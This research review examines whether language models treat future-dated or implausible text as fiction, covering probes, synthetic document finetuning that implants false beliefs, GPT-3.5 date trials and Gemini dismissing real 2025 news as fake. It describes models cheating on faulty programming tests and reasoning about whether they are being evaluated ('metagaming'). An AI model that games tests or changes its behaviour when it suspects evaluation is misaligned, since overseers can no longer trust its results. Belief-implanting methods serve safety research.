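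The directions also reflect how people judge borderline cases. Nearly everyone agrees that a person can stay awake for 5 hours and cannot stay awake for 5 years, but only 53% of participants thought 5 days was possible. A simple statistical model based on the directions in Google's Gemma-2-9B gave a probability of being possible of 0.94 for 5 hours, 0.67 for 5 days and 0.25 for 5 years. When the statistical model used sentence probability instead, it gave about 0.6 for all three.

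A breakthrough paper is harder to classify than any of these events. A proof of a famous conjecture doesn't violate any law of nature, and whether a new superconductor could exist may be an open question in physics. The model usually has to distinguish the improbable from the impossible, and this is the last distinction that models acquire as they grow larger or train for longer. Michaelov's result also suggests that the right technical vocabulary can make a model assign a high probability to an impossible claim, even if it represents the claim internally as impossible.

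### Events after the training cutoff

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test what information they carry. Price, Panickssery and colleagues used probes to distinguish events before a model's training cutoff from events after it, with 90% accuracy.

The later headlines in such a test describe real events, so the probe only separates earlier news from later news. A model could represent an event as new without treating it as invented. The probe might also rely partly on unfamiliar names and topics. Such a test also can't include real headlines from a date as distant as 2045.

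In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) estimated which year language models treat as the present. They gave models openings of the form "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The model's implied current year was the first year for which present and future forms were more probable than past forms. Across 13 base models, it differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average.

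The models appear to learn this from how years and tenses occur together. For OLMo 2, whose training data is public, simple counts of years and tenses in that data gave similar results. When training of the 1-billion-parameter version moved to a second collection of documents, the model's implied year changed from 2021 to 2023, and the year implied by the counts also moved later. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the researchers replaced part of the activations for one year with the corresponding part for another, and the predicted tense changed to match, which shows that the model uses this information when it writes.

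Hubinger and colleagues argued that a model must estimate when its training data ends. This experiment suggests that even base models' grammar reflects a fairly accurate estimate of that date. The experiment doesn't show how much probability the models assign to documents written after it, and their interpretation of a future-dated prompt depends on that probability.

The researchers used a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, to tell chat models that it was a different year. Across 351 target years, the models stated the new year 94.6% of the time when asked, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched the target only 1.7% of the time.

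A model told that it is 2045 might therefore report the date correctly and still write that "in 2040 there will be" an election. In a paper supposedly from 2045, that mistake would be evidence that the date is false. However, a system prompt is a weaker cue than a long document. Several pages that discuss the 2030s in the past tense might shift the model's grammar where one instruction does not, but van Adrichem and colleagues did not test such prompts.

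### What a model treats as true after an invented text

If a model recognises a text as fiction, the text should have little effect on its judgements about the real world. This seems roughly true of well-known fiction, but unfamiliar invented content disrupts those judgements more.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open base and chat models. They put 100 invented statements before a true one and asked the models whether the last statement was true, false or neither. Some of the invented statements came from popular fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, the city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used names the researchers had generated to be new to the models, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

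Unfamiliar names such as Norminsk generally disrupted models' judgements more than familiar fictional names such as Bikini Bottom. After reading the unfamiliar names, models often stopped accepting over half of the true statements they had accepted before. Newly coined terms are also unfamiliar, so a paper from 2045 that is full of them might disrupt a model's judgements more than a famous novel would.

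But the researchers counted both "false" and "neither" as withdrawing a belief. After 100 statements about places that don't exist, a model might wrongly infer that a statement about a real city also belongs to an invented world, and answer "neither" without having forgotten where the city is.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, compared a story with role play, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, then applied it after various conversations. To keep the probe from merely detecting which answer the model was likely to give, they included examples in which a user had declared "opposite day" and the model deliberately gave wrong answers.

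In one conversation, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. Gemma had not written this conversation, but the researchers replayed it as if Gemma had. Gemma answered 77.8% of questions about the conversation's topic correctly before the replay and none correctly afterwards. The probe's results also reversed, so that it now classified false answers on the topic as factual. Accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

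Two stories had a much smaller effect than the role play did. After the model wrote a science fiction story, at the user's request, about a civilization that lives inside the sun, the probe gave almost the same results as before, even for questions about the story's subject. A story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious caused a somewhat larger shift.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the changes come from role-playing rather than a lasting change in belief. When they replayed an argument in which two copies of a model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. Further training on invented documents can implant claims more durably, but here they changed only the context.

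The experiment covers only a few conversations and does not establish what causes the shifts, but it suggests that the effect of a future-dated prompt could depend on how the model interprets it. If the model treats the prompt as a request for a story, its representation of what is factual may hardly change. If it continues as a researcher living in 2045, that representation may shift to suit the role, at least for the topic of the paper.

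This also makes it difficult to check with a probe whether a model believes a paper dated 2045. A probe trained on short factual questions could be applied to the paper's claims, but after the conversation about chakras, such a probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A high score for a claim in the paper could mean that the model believes the claim, or only that the claim suits the character it is playing.

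## What models learn from implausible documents and documents marked as false

Researchers can also test whether models treat invented text as fiction by training them on documents that assert something false, then asking them about the real world. A model can learn to predict such documents either by coming to represent the claim as true or by learning only that documents of this kind contain it. Models seem to do the latter with famous fiction, since they can describe Hogwarts in detail and still answer that it doesn't exist. If they treated all implausible text this way, training on it wouldn't change their beliefs about the world.

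### How synthetic document finetuning works

In *synthetic document finetuning*, researchers train an existing model further on invented documents that all assert a chosen claim, to see whether the model comes to believe it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims and measured how firmly each one was believed after training.

For each claim, they began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. In one such world, financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The description names the researcher who discovered this in 2018, a brain-imaging study that explains it and a hedge fund that profits from it.

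A language model then listed kinds of documents that such a world would contain, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for a total of 20 million tokens.

Next, the researchers mixed the invented documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, to predict the text of both, much as developers train a base model. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. To reduce this further, the researchers began every invented document with a short neutral tag, which the model received as input but was not trained to predict. The model then volunteered the claim less often when the tag was absent, though it still answered questions in line with the claim.

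In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report the opposite problem at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, where models recalled a claim when asked directly but ignored it in tasks where it mattered. The team dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages, to get the models to use what they had learned. A model that repeats a claim when asked may therefore not have absorbed it deeply.

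### Plausible and egregious claims

Slocum and colleagues chose claims that ranged from believable to absurd. The most believable described events just after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Nothing in the model's earlier training text contradicts these claims. False events from before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, contradict that text but not basic knowledge of the world.

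"Subtle" claims are technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" claims conflict with basic science or history, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The researchers say a model believes a claim if the claim behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They first tested whether the model used the claim when a question did not mention it. For example, they asked a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each response was consistent with the false claim or the truth.

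They also challenged the model's belief. In one test, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim. In a third, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. For comparison, they put each claim in the system prompt of an unmodified Llama, using the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible.

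The trained model used most of the claims in practical tasks, but used the egregious ones much less reliably. The prompted model did about as well, and the two differed clearly only in the challenges. One false claim was that Kansas voters approved a constitutional amendment in August 2022 to remove abortion protections, which they actually rejected. After the warning about false finetuning, the trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered that it had been defeated.

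Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, switched between the false claim and the truth in at most 10% of its chains of reasoning. Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

Beliefs in egregious claims were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Belief in egregious claims also depended more on varied training text. When the researchers used 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000 different ones, keeping the amount of training the same, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%. Belief in the more plausible claims did not fall.

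The results for events after the cutoff are harder to interpret. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false versions denied that they happened. The unmodified model already rated many of the false versions as more likely than the true ones. It also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions because the events were too recent, compared with 20% after training. The scores exclude these refusals.

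Probes gave similar results. A truth probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

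How plausible the model found a claim before training predicted fairly well how firmly it believed the claim afterwards. The best measure of plausibility was the probability that the unmodified model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own ratings of plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted belief less well. The information about plausibility that researchers have found inside unmodified models therefore seems to affect what those models learn.

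The evidence that models store the implausible claims as fiction is weaker. Slocum and colleagues broke the stricter probe down into simpler features and found that one of them responds to "what if" scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the Moon. This feature made the probe more likely to classify a claim as false, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like hypothetical situations. But the probe also relied on features for what is normal or conventional, and the synthetic documents contained many more words for surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected how the documents were written.

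### Notices that a document is false

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether an explicit label would stop the model from learning a claim. They opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer notice also summarized the claim and identified which parts were untrue. Another described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

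All of these notices weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model still identified the notice and recognised that the documents were false.

The notices may have added little because the model could already detect that something was wrong with the documents. Before training, Llama rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic even without a notice, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. This gap between detection and learning resembles the one that Zhou and colleagues found with invented academic concepts.

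Signs of a credible source also mattered little. Belief stayed about the same when the researchers replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous or believable invented ones, or removed them. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also changed the documents in other ways. Consistency with the invented world and clear repetition of its claims had a much larger effect than realism.

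An instruction to pretend did keep the model from adopting false claims. Its training conversations opened with a system prompt that described the invented world, labelled it false and told the model to act as if it were true. When the researchers removed the prompt after training, the model did not treat even the plausible claims as true. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role rather than how it answers in its usual character.

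A simpler explanation for part of this result is that the system prompt already contained the false claims, so the model could predict the replies in training without learning anything new about the world. However, the longer notice also summarised the claims and did not protect the model. Full protection required both the instruction to pretend and the chat format. Conversations with only a notice of falsehood still implanted the plausible claims, while the instruction at the top of ordinary documents blocked egregious claims but only partly weakened the others.

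The notices helped the models only when a claim already conflicted with what they had learned. A careful human reader, by contrast, would have no reason left to believe a plausible news story after learning that it was fabricated, and would need the notice less for an absurd one.

This suggests that implausibility and a label of falsehood work together, but the effect could also come from the amount of training. Belief in the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents, and the main experiments used 40,000, so a label could have made each document less persuasive without lowering the final score. Belief in egregious claims was still growing at that point, so the same weakening would have been visible. Repeating the experiment with 2,000 documents per claim would help separate these explanations.

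Even with the notices, including the heading about Makebelievistan, the documents still read like news reports or textbooks rather than fiction. The experiment therefore shows that a label alone does not stop a plausible claim from spreading into a model's other answers, but it does not test stories with characters and a plot. Models may keep Hogwarts separate from real-world facts because novels are written differently, or because many other texts describe Hogwarts as fictional.

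Training on false documents can weaken a model's general ability to tell real things from fictional ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models to complete "It is" with "real" or "fictional" for real things, well-known fictional things such as Hogwarts, and newly invented things such as the Ondari River. The original model separated the real from the invented well, but models finetuned on documents about a single false claim lost this ability.

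### Why a prompt is different

Training a model on 40,000 documents that repeat a claim changes its parameters, and many of those changes favour the claim even if each document opens with a warning. The parameters stay fixed when one of these documents appears in a prompt, and how the model classifies the document directly affects what it writes next. A model could therefore learn a claim from documents marked as fake and still continue one of them as a hoax.

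The date of a document may also matter less in training. The documents about Indonesia's withdrawal from BRICS described events after the model's cutoff, and the model learned such claims readily. But the dates were close to the cutoff, and slightly later dates are not unusual in training because developers often train models on newer text after older text. The claims were also ordinary political news.

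Sutradhar and Roger compared training with prompting more directly. They put false claims in Qwen3-8B's system prompt, inside tags that marked them as facts. In one test, the unmodified model went along with the claim in 30% of its responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. When the researchers decoded the model's activations into words, words like "false" and "wrong" were more prominent than when the prompt contained no claim. The model could go along with the claim while still representing it as untrue.

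They then trained a single model on documents about many different claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tags. On simple questions about new claims, the share of responses that accepted the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 claims, and to 86% after 10,000. So how a model treats a claim in its prompt depends partly on training. When contradicted directly, though, the model stuck to a claim less firmly than a model finetuned on that particular claim. It also remained more likely to attribute a claim to the prompt if it concerned events after the cutoff, such as CERN announcing a new fundamental force in March 2026.

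Labelling content in a prompt doesn't fully stop models from using it either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models received a reliable and an unreliable source and had to summarise the subject while ignoring the unreliable one, which was sometimes fan fiction. No model kept the unreliable source out of its summaries completely. This is evidence that the source influenced what the models wrote, but not that they believed it.

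How a claim reaches a model in a prompt seems to matter more than how credible a claim looks in training. Slocum and colleagues gave models the same description of a true or false world through several channels. The description influenced the models' answers least when it came in a system prompt and most when it came in a made-up web page returned by a search tool.

The same idea can have opposite effects in a prompt and in training documents. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied models that learn to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting faulty tests, which can also make them behave badly in unrelated situations. Using a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable during this training prevented the wider bad behaviour. The researchers then tried to get the same effect in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way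 to find flaws.

The model passed Jose and Stastny's tests of belief, including challenges and debates. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. They suggest that training on documents can add a new association more reliably than it can override an old one. In another experiment, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views led models to adopt those views once they had learned to cheat.

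## Tests of GPT-3.5 with future dates and impossible titles

Hubinger and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a few trials of prompts of this kind on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had post-trained both to follow instructions, but a user could still type the start of a document, rather than a chat message, and the model would continue it. OpenAI shut both models down in January 2024, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the trials exactly.

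### Titles that promise a solution

The first prompt was just a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Text-davinci-003 generated a continuation saying that, unfortunately, "there is no single solution" and calling for a comprehensive approach. The continuation then recommended defining the AI system's goals and building a framework that includes ethical considerations.

Hubinger and colleagues interpret this as a prediction that a paper with such a title is far more likely to discuss what a solution might involve than to contain one. They add that this seems true of any such paper written today.

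No real document contains what the title describes, but the model continued it as a general article on the subject, not as a story, a hoax or a parody. A general article is about the most ordinary document that could have this title. This resembles the misdated paper in the worked example, where the most likely explanation of a strange prompt was a mundane one. So an impossible claim doesn't always lead a model toward fiction.

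Post-training could also explain the result, since a model trained on human ratings may write in this measured style under almost any title. The online essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* describes the same difficulty with dates, since a news article that ChatGPT writes from 2030 could be a real extrapolation, a set of science fiction tropes or text optimised to sound helpful.

Hubinger and colleagues tried some of the prompts on davinci, the base model of the older GPT-3 family. At the setting they used, it mostly repeated itself or recited memorised passages. They report that it didn't seem to treat the title as the heading of a real solution, but they quote none of its output.

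They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation. This time text-davinci-003 wrote an introduction to a report that "presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem". According to the introduction, the report would set out principles and strategies and then discuss their implications.

The second text, though it looks like a more serious attempt, is evidence only that the model predicted a document whose authors claim a solution. A model that could solve the problem, but predicted that the report's human authors could not, would write much the same introduction, and so would a model that could not solve it. Hubinger and colleagues make this point and regard it as the main problem with prompts that supply a text rather than a fact.

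The added words make the model more likely to write a technical report, and technical reports usually state their achievements in the introduction. The training data doesn't connect that style with a working solution, because no document in it contains one. The quoted sample also ends with the introduction, before any of the promised principles appear.

Testing whether the ARC label improved the research would require letting the model finish both documents and having experts grade them without seeing the titles. A problem with a checkable answer would also help, because a more confident introduction is not evidence of better work. If the label raised the share of correct proofs from 10% to 20%, for example, that would be evidence that the research had improved.

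### One sample per prompt

The researchers say that they quoted their first output for each prompt rather than selecting the best. This rules out selection bias, but it leaves only one text for each prompt.

They also generated the samples at *zero temperature*, a setting at which the model always adds the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. If "Unfortunately" had a 30% chance of opening the article and no other token had more than 20%, the zero-temperature output would always open with "Unfortunately", even though 70% of random draws would open differently. A tiny change to the prompt could also make another token the most probable and change the rest of the text, so two outputs can look like opposite judgements when the underlying probabilities have barely changed.

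An earlier version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues had an example that added a future date to the title instead of the ARC label. The date had presumably seemed to produce a more serious attempt, since the ARC label later took its place in the argument. The researchers removed the example after further tests with future dates convinced them that the effect "wasn't clearly real".

This withdrawal is probably the most informative result for anyone hoping to prompt for research from 2045, because people sympathetic to the proposal stopped trusting their own promising example when they looked more closely. The paper gives no figures from the further tests, so the withdrawal doesn't establish that future dates have no effect. The ARC example rests on the same kind of evidence, and the paper reports no comparable follow-up for it.

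### Newspaper articles with changed dates

In a further test, the researchers showed text-davinci-002 excerpts from newspaper articles with various dates and asked whether they were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022, including some that it had accepted with an earlier date. It did so even when the text contained no obvious clue to when it was written.

The model was inconsistent, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed problems that a careful reader would notice. It accepted a report of snow in New York dated July, and a report on the Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds no midterms.

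A model that reasoned well from a firm training cutoff would be more likely to reject an article the further its date fell past that cutoff. Accepting articles dated 2100 after rejecting them when dated 2050 doesn't fit that pattern. The model may have accepted 2100 because many climate projections end in that year, so it appears in a lot of serious writing. Or the model may have put nearly equal probability on both answers for many of the articles, so that any change of year could change the answer.

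The paper emphasises articles that the model accepted with an early date and then rejected with a late one, but such articles could appear even if the date had no overall effect. Suppose the model accepts 70 out of 100 articles with either date, but changing the year changes which ones. With the later date, it rejects 21 of the 70 articles it had accepted and accepts 21 of the 30 it had rejected. Someone who looked only at the articles accepted with the early date would find 21 that seemed to be rejected because of their later date.

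The useful figure is therefore the difference between the two kinds of change, but the paper doesn't give a count of either, or the number of articles. The word "often" suggests the researchers saw more rejections than acceptances among the changes, but readers can't check how many more.

The same article was dated 2018, 2050 and 2100. In 2023 any future date had to be false, so "inauthentic" was the right answer for the future-dated versions. A model could reach that answer by detecting that prose from the 2010s doesn't suit 2050, even if it had no general tendency to treat future text as invented.

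I doubt that this explains much, though, because a model that overlooks snow in July is unlikely to notice that an article's style is thirty years out of date. If the effect is real, the year itself probably caused it. The missed clues therefore support the researchers' interpretation, but they also suggest that the model judged authenticity poorly.

Even then, an inauthentic text may be a forgery, a short story or a real article with a typo in the date, and each would continue differently. The test covered the model's verdict on the text but not what the model would write next. Chat models' answers to Zhou and colleagues' exam questions about invented concepts showed that the two can differ widely.

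### What "today" refers to

Hubinger and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to continue prompts from the standpoint of a person living now, even when they explicitly told it not to. For example, it used "today" to mean the actual present rather than the future date in the prompt.

They take this as a sign that the model was simulating a counterfactual present. It is weaker evidence that the model was writing fiction, because a competent novelist writing as somebody in 2045 would use "today" to mean 2045. A text that uses "today" to mean some other year looks more like an ordinary present-day article with a strange date on it.

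The mistake may also have little to do with how the model interprets the document. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that chat models' verb tenses sometimes barely change when the system prompt gives a new year. In a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, the year implied by the tenses stayed between 2019 and 2030 even when the prompt gave years as distant as 1900 and 2250.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested newer chat models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, and some did better. The largest Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, matched the prompted year in 53.3% of cases and the 9-billion-parameter version in only 1.1%, although both stated the year correctly every time. GPT-3.5 may have had the same weakness, in which case its use of "today" would be evidence about its grammar, not about how it interpreted the document.

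Hubinger and colleagues only "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction, and they say the question needs more study. They note that direct evidence is hard to get without good tools for examining a model's internal workings. Their observations make it plausible that a future date lowered GPT-3.5's estimate that a text was authentic, but not that the date made it write in the style of fiction.

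### Base models since 2023

No one seems to have published a repeat of either trial on a base model, although an unpublished or obscure one may exist. This would remove the confounding effect of post-training.

Simply asking a base model the newspaper question wouldn't work, however, because the answer would depend on what kind of document the model treated the prompt as. Van Adrichem and colleagues had this problem when they used base versions of OLMo 2 to complete sentences such as "The year is". After their final stage of pretraining, the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters gave average years of 2011 and 2016, although their verb tenses implied 2023 and 2024. The stated year also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. A test on base models should therefore measure the text they generate or the probabilities they assign, instead of asking them to assess a text.

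Models trained only on text from before a chosen year are the most promising for this. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. For either model, a newspaper from 1960 is a real document from the future. No real document from 2045 exists yet to show a current model, so older cutoffs allow a comparison that the original tests could not make.

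So far, researchers have mainly measured how probable descriptions of later events are under these models. They add up the negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to a short description's tokens, then divide by the description's length in bytes to get a score in bits per byte. For example, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte would add 20 bits to a 100-byte description, making it about a million (2²⁰) times less probable.

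Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from the "On This Day" feature of the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise for events shortly before each historical model's cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. It stayed fairly flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model used for comparison.

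These results confirm that later events are unfamiliar to the models. They don't show whether the models treat a report of such an event as fiction, because a name like "Sputnik" is improbable to a model from 1930 in any genre. Luo and colleagues also put the description before the year, so the year can't affect the description's probability. Luo and colleagues mention studying how a model reacts to "future" events as future work.

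*Lüshi-1840*, which presents a model of classical Chinese, comes a little closer. It tests the model on long annals that historians compiled after the model's cutoff. The entries are arranged by the year they describe, and some describe events from before the cutoff. This should make it easier to separate the effect of later events from that of later writing, but the paper again measures surprise rather than genre.

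A direct test would give talkie the opening paragraphs of real newspaper articles from the 1950s, once with the true date and once with a date in the 1920s. The researchers would generate many continuations of each version and count how many turned into stories. They would need to choose articles on timeless subjects such as the weather, because an article about a nuclear power station would look like science fiction with either date. If the true date produced more stories, that would be good evidence that models associate future dates with fiction even when the document is real.

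Families of smaller models with different training cutoffs offer an even cleaner comparison. *Wieszcz-XIX*, which introduces models trained on old Polish texts, lists several such families. One of them, TiMaGPT, consists of twelve English models trained on Wikipedia and news, with cutoff years between 2011 and 2022. An article dated 2016 is future-dated for the earlier models and ordinary for the later ones, so researchers could give them all the same text and date. That would remove the worry that a year like 2050 is odd for some other reason. But each TiMaGPT model is only about the size of the smallest GPT-2, so its continuations may be too poor to classify. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to passages of fiction and journalism might work better.

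Historical models also have imperfect cutoffs. Talkie has some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, including one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running series that library records dated by their first volume. A few leaked documents could matter more here than in a test of knowledge. Real 1960s text in the training data might lead a model to give genuine future documents a small initial weight, which made a large difference in the worked example.

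The only evidence so far about genre from these models is anecdotal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that talkie, when asked about the world in 2026, predicted a Europe of a billion people, covered in iron railroads, with steamships connecting London and New York in ten days. The journalist compared the prediction to a Victorian futurist novel.

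The comparison fits in one respect, because talkie's forecast for 2026 is slower than the ships of its own time. The fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days by 1930. A model extending the trends in its training data should have predicted faster ships, while one imitating a nineteenth-century prediction could easily have written ten days. But talkie might also be bad at forecasting. This is only one answer, apparently from the chat version, and the prompt was for a prediction about 2026, not a document written in that year.

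## When chat models take the present, or a strange scenario, for fiction

Anyone who gives a chat model today's news is showing it a genuine document from its future, because its training cutoff is usually months in the past. Researchers don't need a model whose training data ends in 1930 for this. If models tend to treat future-dated text as fiction, some should mistake the present for fiction, and Google's Gemini models have done so repeatedly.

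### Gemini and the year 2025

An early case appears in *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a thread on Google's developer forum. A user showed Gemini 2.5 a document that cited articles from January and March 2025. The model gave the current date as 3 April 2025 but took the articles as a sign that the document was written "from a future perspective", perhaps as a scenario analysis. It advised rewriting events from those months as future possibilities.

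The model had the right date but still placed the previous three months in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the year a chat model gives and the year its verb tenses imply.

In another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes uploading a picture from a security camera and being told by Gemini that the year was wrong. The user played along and eventually convinced the model that they came from the future. Gemini still treated April 2024 as the present, and explained the picture as information the user was somehow sending from 2025. However, a claim to come from the future may also seem like an invitation to play a game.

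In the best-known case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model would not accept that it was 2025. In his account, quoted in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he showed it articles, images and Google image search results, and it called all of them fake. It accused him of using generative AI to trick it and listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were fake.

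Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model confirmed the date and conceded that he was right. He also suspected that he had received an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ran only through 2024.

The exchange follows the logic of the worked example with invented numbers. If a model initially assigns almost no probability to the year being 2025, many convincing articles suggest a very thorough forger. The search tool may have convinced the model because a user can fake an upload more easily than a search result. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that a claim influenced a model's answers most when it seemed to come from a search tool.

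Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, found Gemini 3 treating her newsletter as fiction while editing it, much as Karpathy's Gemini had taken real documents for forgeries. Google shows users a lightly summarised version of the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it generates before an answer. In Blair's case, the summary described the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The system prompt had given the date as 18 November 2025, but the reasoning treated that date as the future and placed the real world in 2023 or 2024. It also assigned GPT-5, already a real product, to an "imagined future".

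Blair couldn't have seen this from the edits she received. According to the summary, Gemini was checking the text for "flow, clarity, and internal consistency", which an editor would also check in a novel. She may have asked for nothing more. But a model that takes an article for fiction has less reason to point out factual mistakes, and a writer who saw only the edits wouldn't know why it hadn't mentioned them.

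Three months later, the problem persisted even when Gemini had search results. In February 2026, jefftk, in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, described asking it who led the US Department of War. Gemini answered correctly, but wrote in its reasoning that the news snippets came from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which "screams alternate reality or satire to me". When he asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini's reasoning described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative.

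When asked about the vice president hosting a podcast, Gemini concluded that the search results were simulated and that somebody was testing how it handled information about the future. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026, it considered several possible explanations, including a faulty system clock, a request for predictions, a fictional setting and a special testing mode. jefftk found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but used a lot of time and tokens to do so.

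These cases are good evidence that a chat model can treat a true frame as false. Fiction is only one of the explanations it may reach, since the same family of models took real text for forgery, satire, forecasting and a test. The evidence that this changes the finished text is much weaker. Blair got ordinary edits and jefftk got ordinary answers, and none of them read like a story. Post-training seems to have kept the answers close to what the users wanted, regardless of how the models interpreted the documents in their reasoning.

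*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a user who was converting a website with Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Gemini offered to add links to support some statements about a war, but every link was dead. When the user asked about this, Gemini said it had thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini website supplied good links for the same request. However, Gemini gave this explanation after the fact, and language models also invent links when they have no trouble with the date. A difference in access to search could also explain why only the website's links worked.

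### Why Gemini doubts the date

One proposed explanation is that Gemini takes late 2025 for fiction because every document in its training text written as if late 2025 were the present was hypothetical. The objection to prompts dated 2045 rests on the same reasoning.

This predicts that Gemini will stop suspecting its surroundings when nothing in the prompt reveals the date. When Blair asked Gemini during a casual coding task how likely it was to be in an evaluation, it put the chance at between 10% and 65%. That doesn't clearly contradict the prediction, because her question raised the idea and the system prompt may have included the date. A proper test would compare Gemini's responses to the same tasks with and without any sign of the year.

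The explanation also seems too broad, because every chat model's training text ends before people start using it, yet most of the complaints are about Gemini. But the problem may be more common in other models than the complaints suggest. In a quick, informal comparison, two versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models, showed disbelief about dates, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did.

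Blair suspects reinforcement learning instead. The tasks in this training are artificial, and many resemble the evaluations developers later use. A model trained on enough of them could learn to treat any task as an evaluation. She adds that this tendency might have raised Gemini's test scores, which would give Google little reason to remove it.

OpenAI found a related pattern in its own models. By the end of a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, some of the models' reasoning contained elaborate "metagaming", in which they considered whether they were being tested and what the test rewarded. This makes Blair's suggestion plausible for Gemini, but the evidence comes from another company's training and doesn't concern dates.

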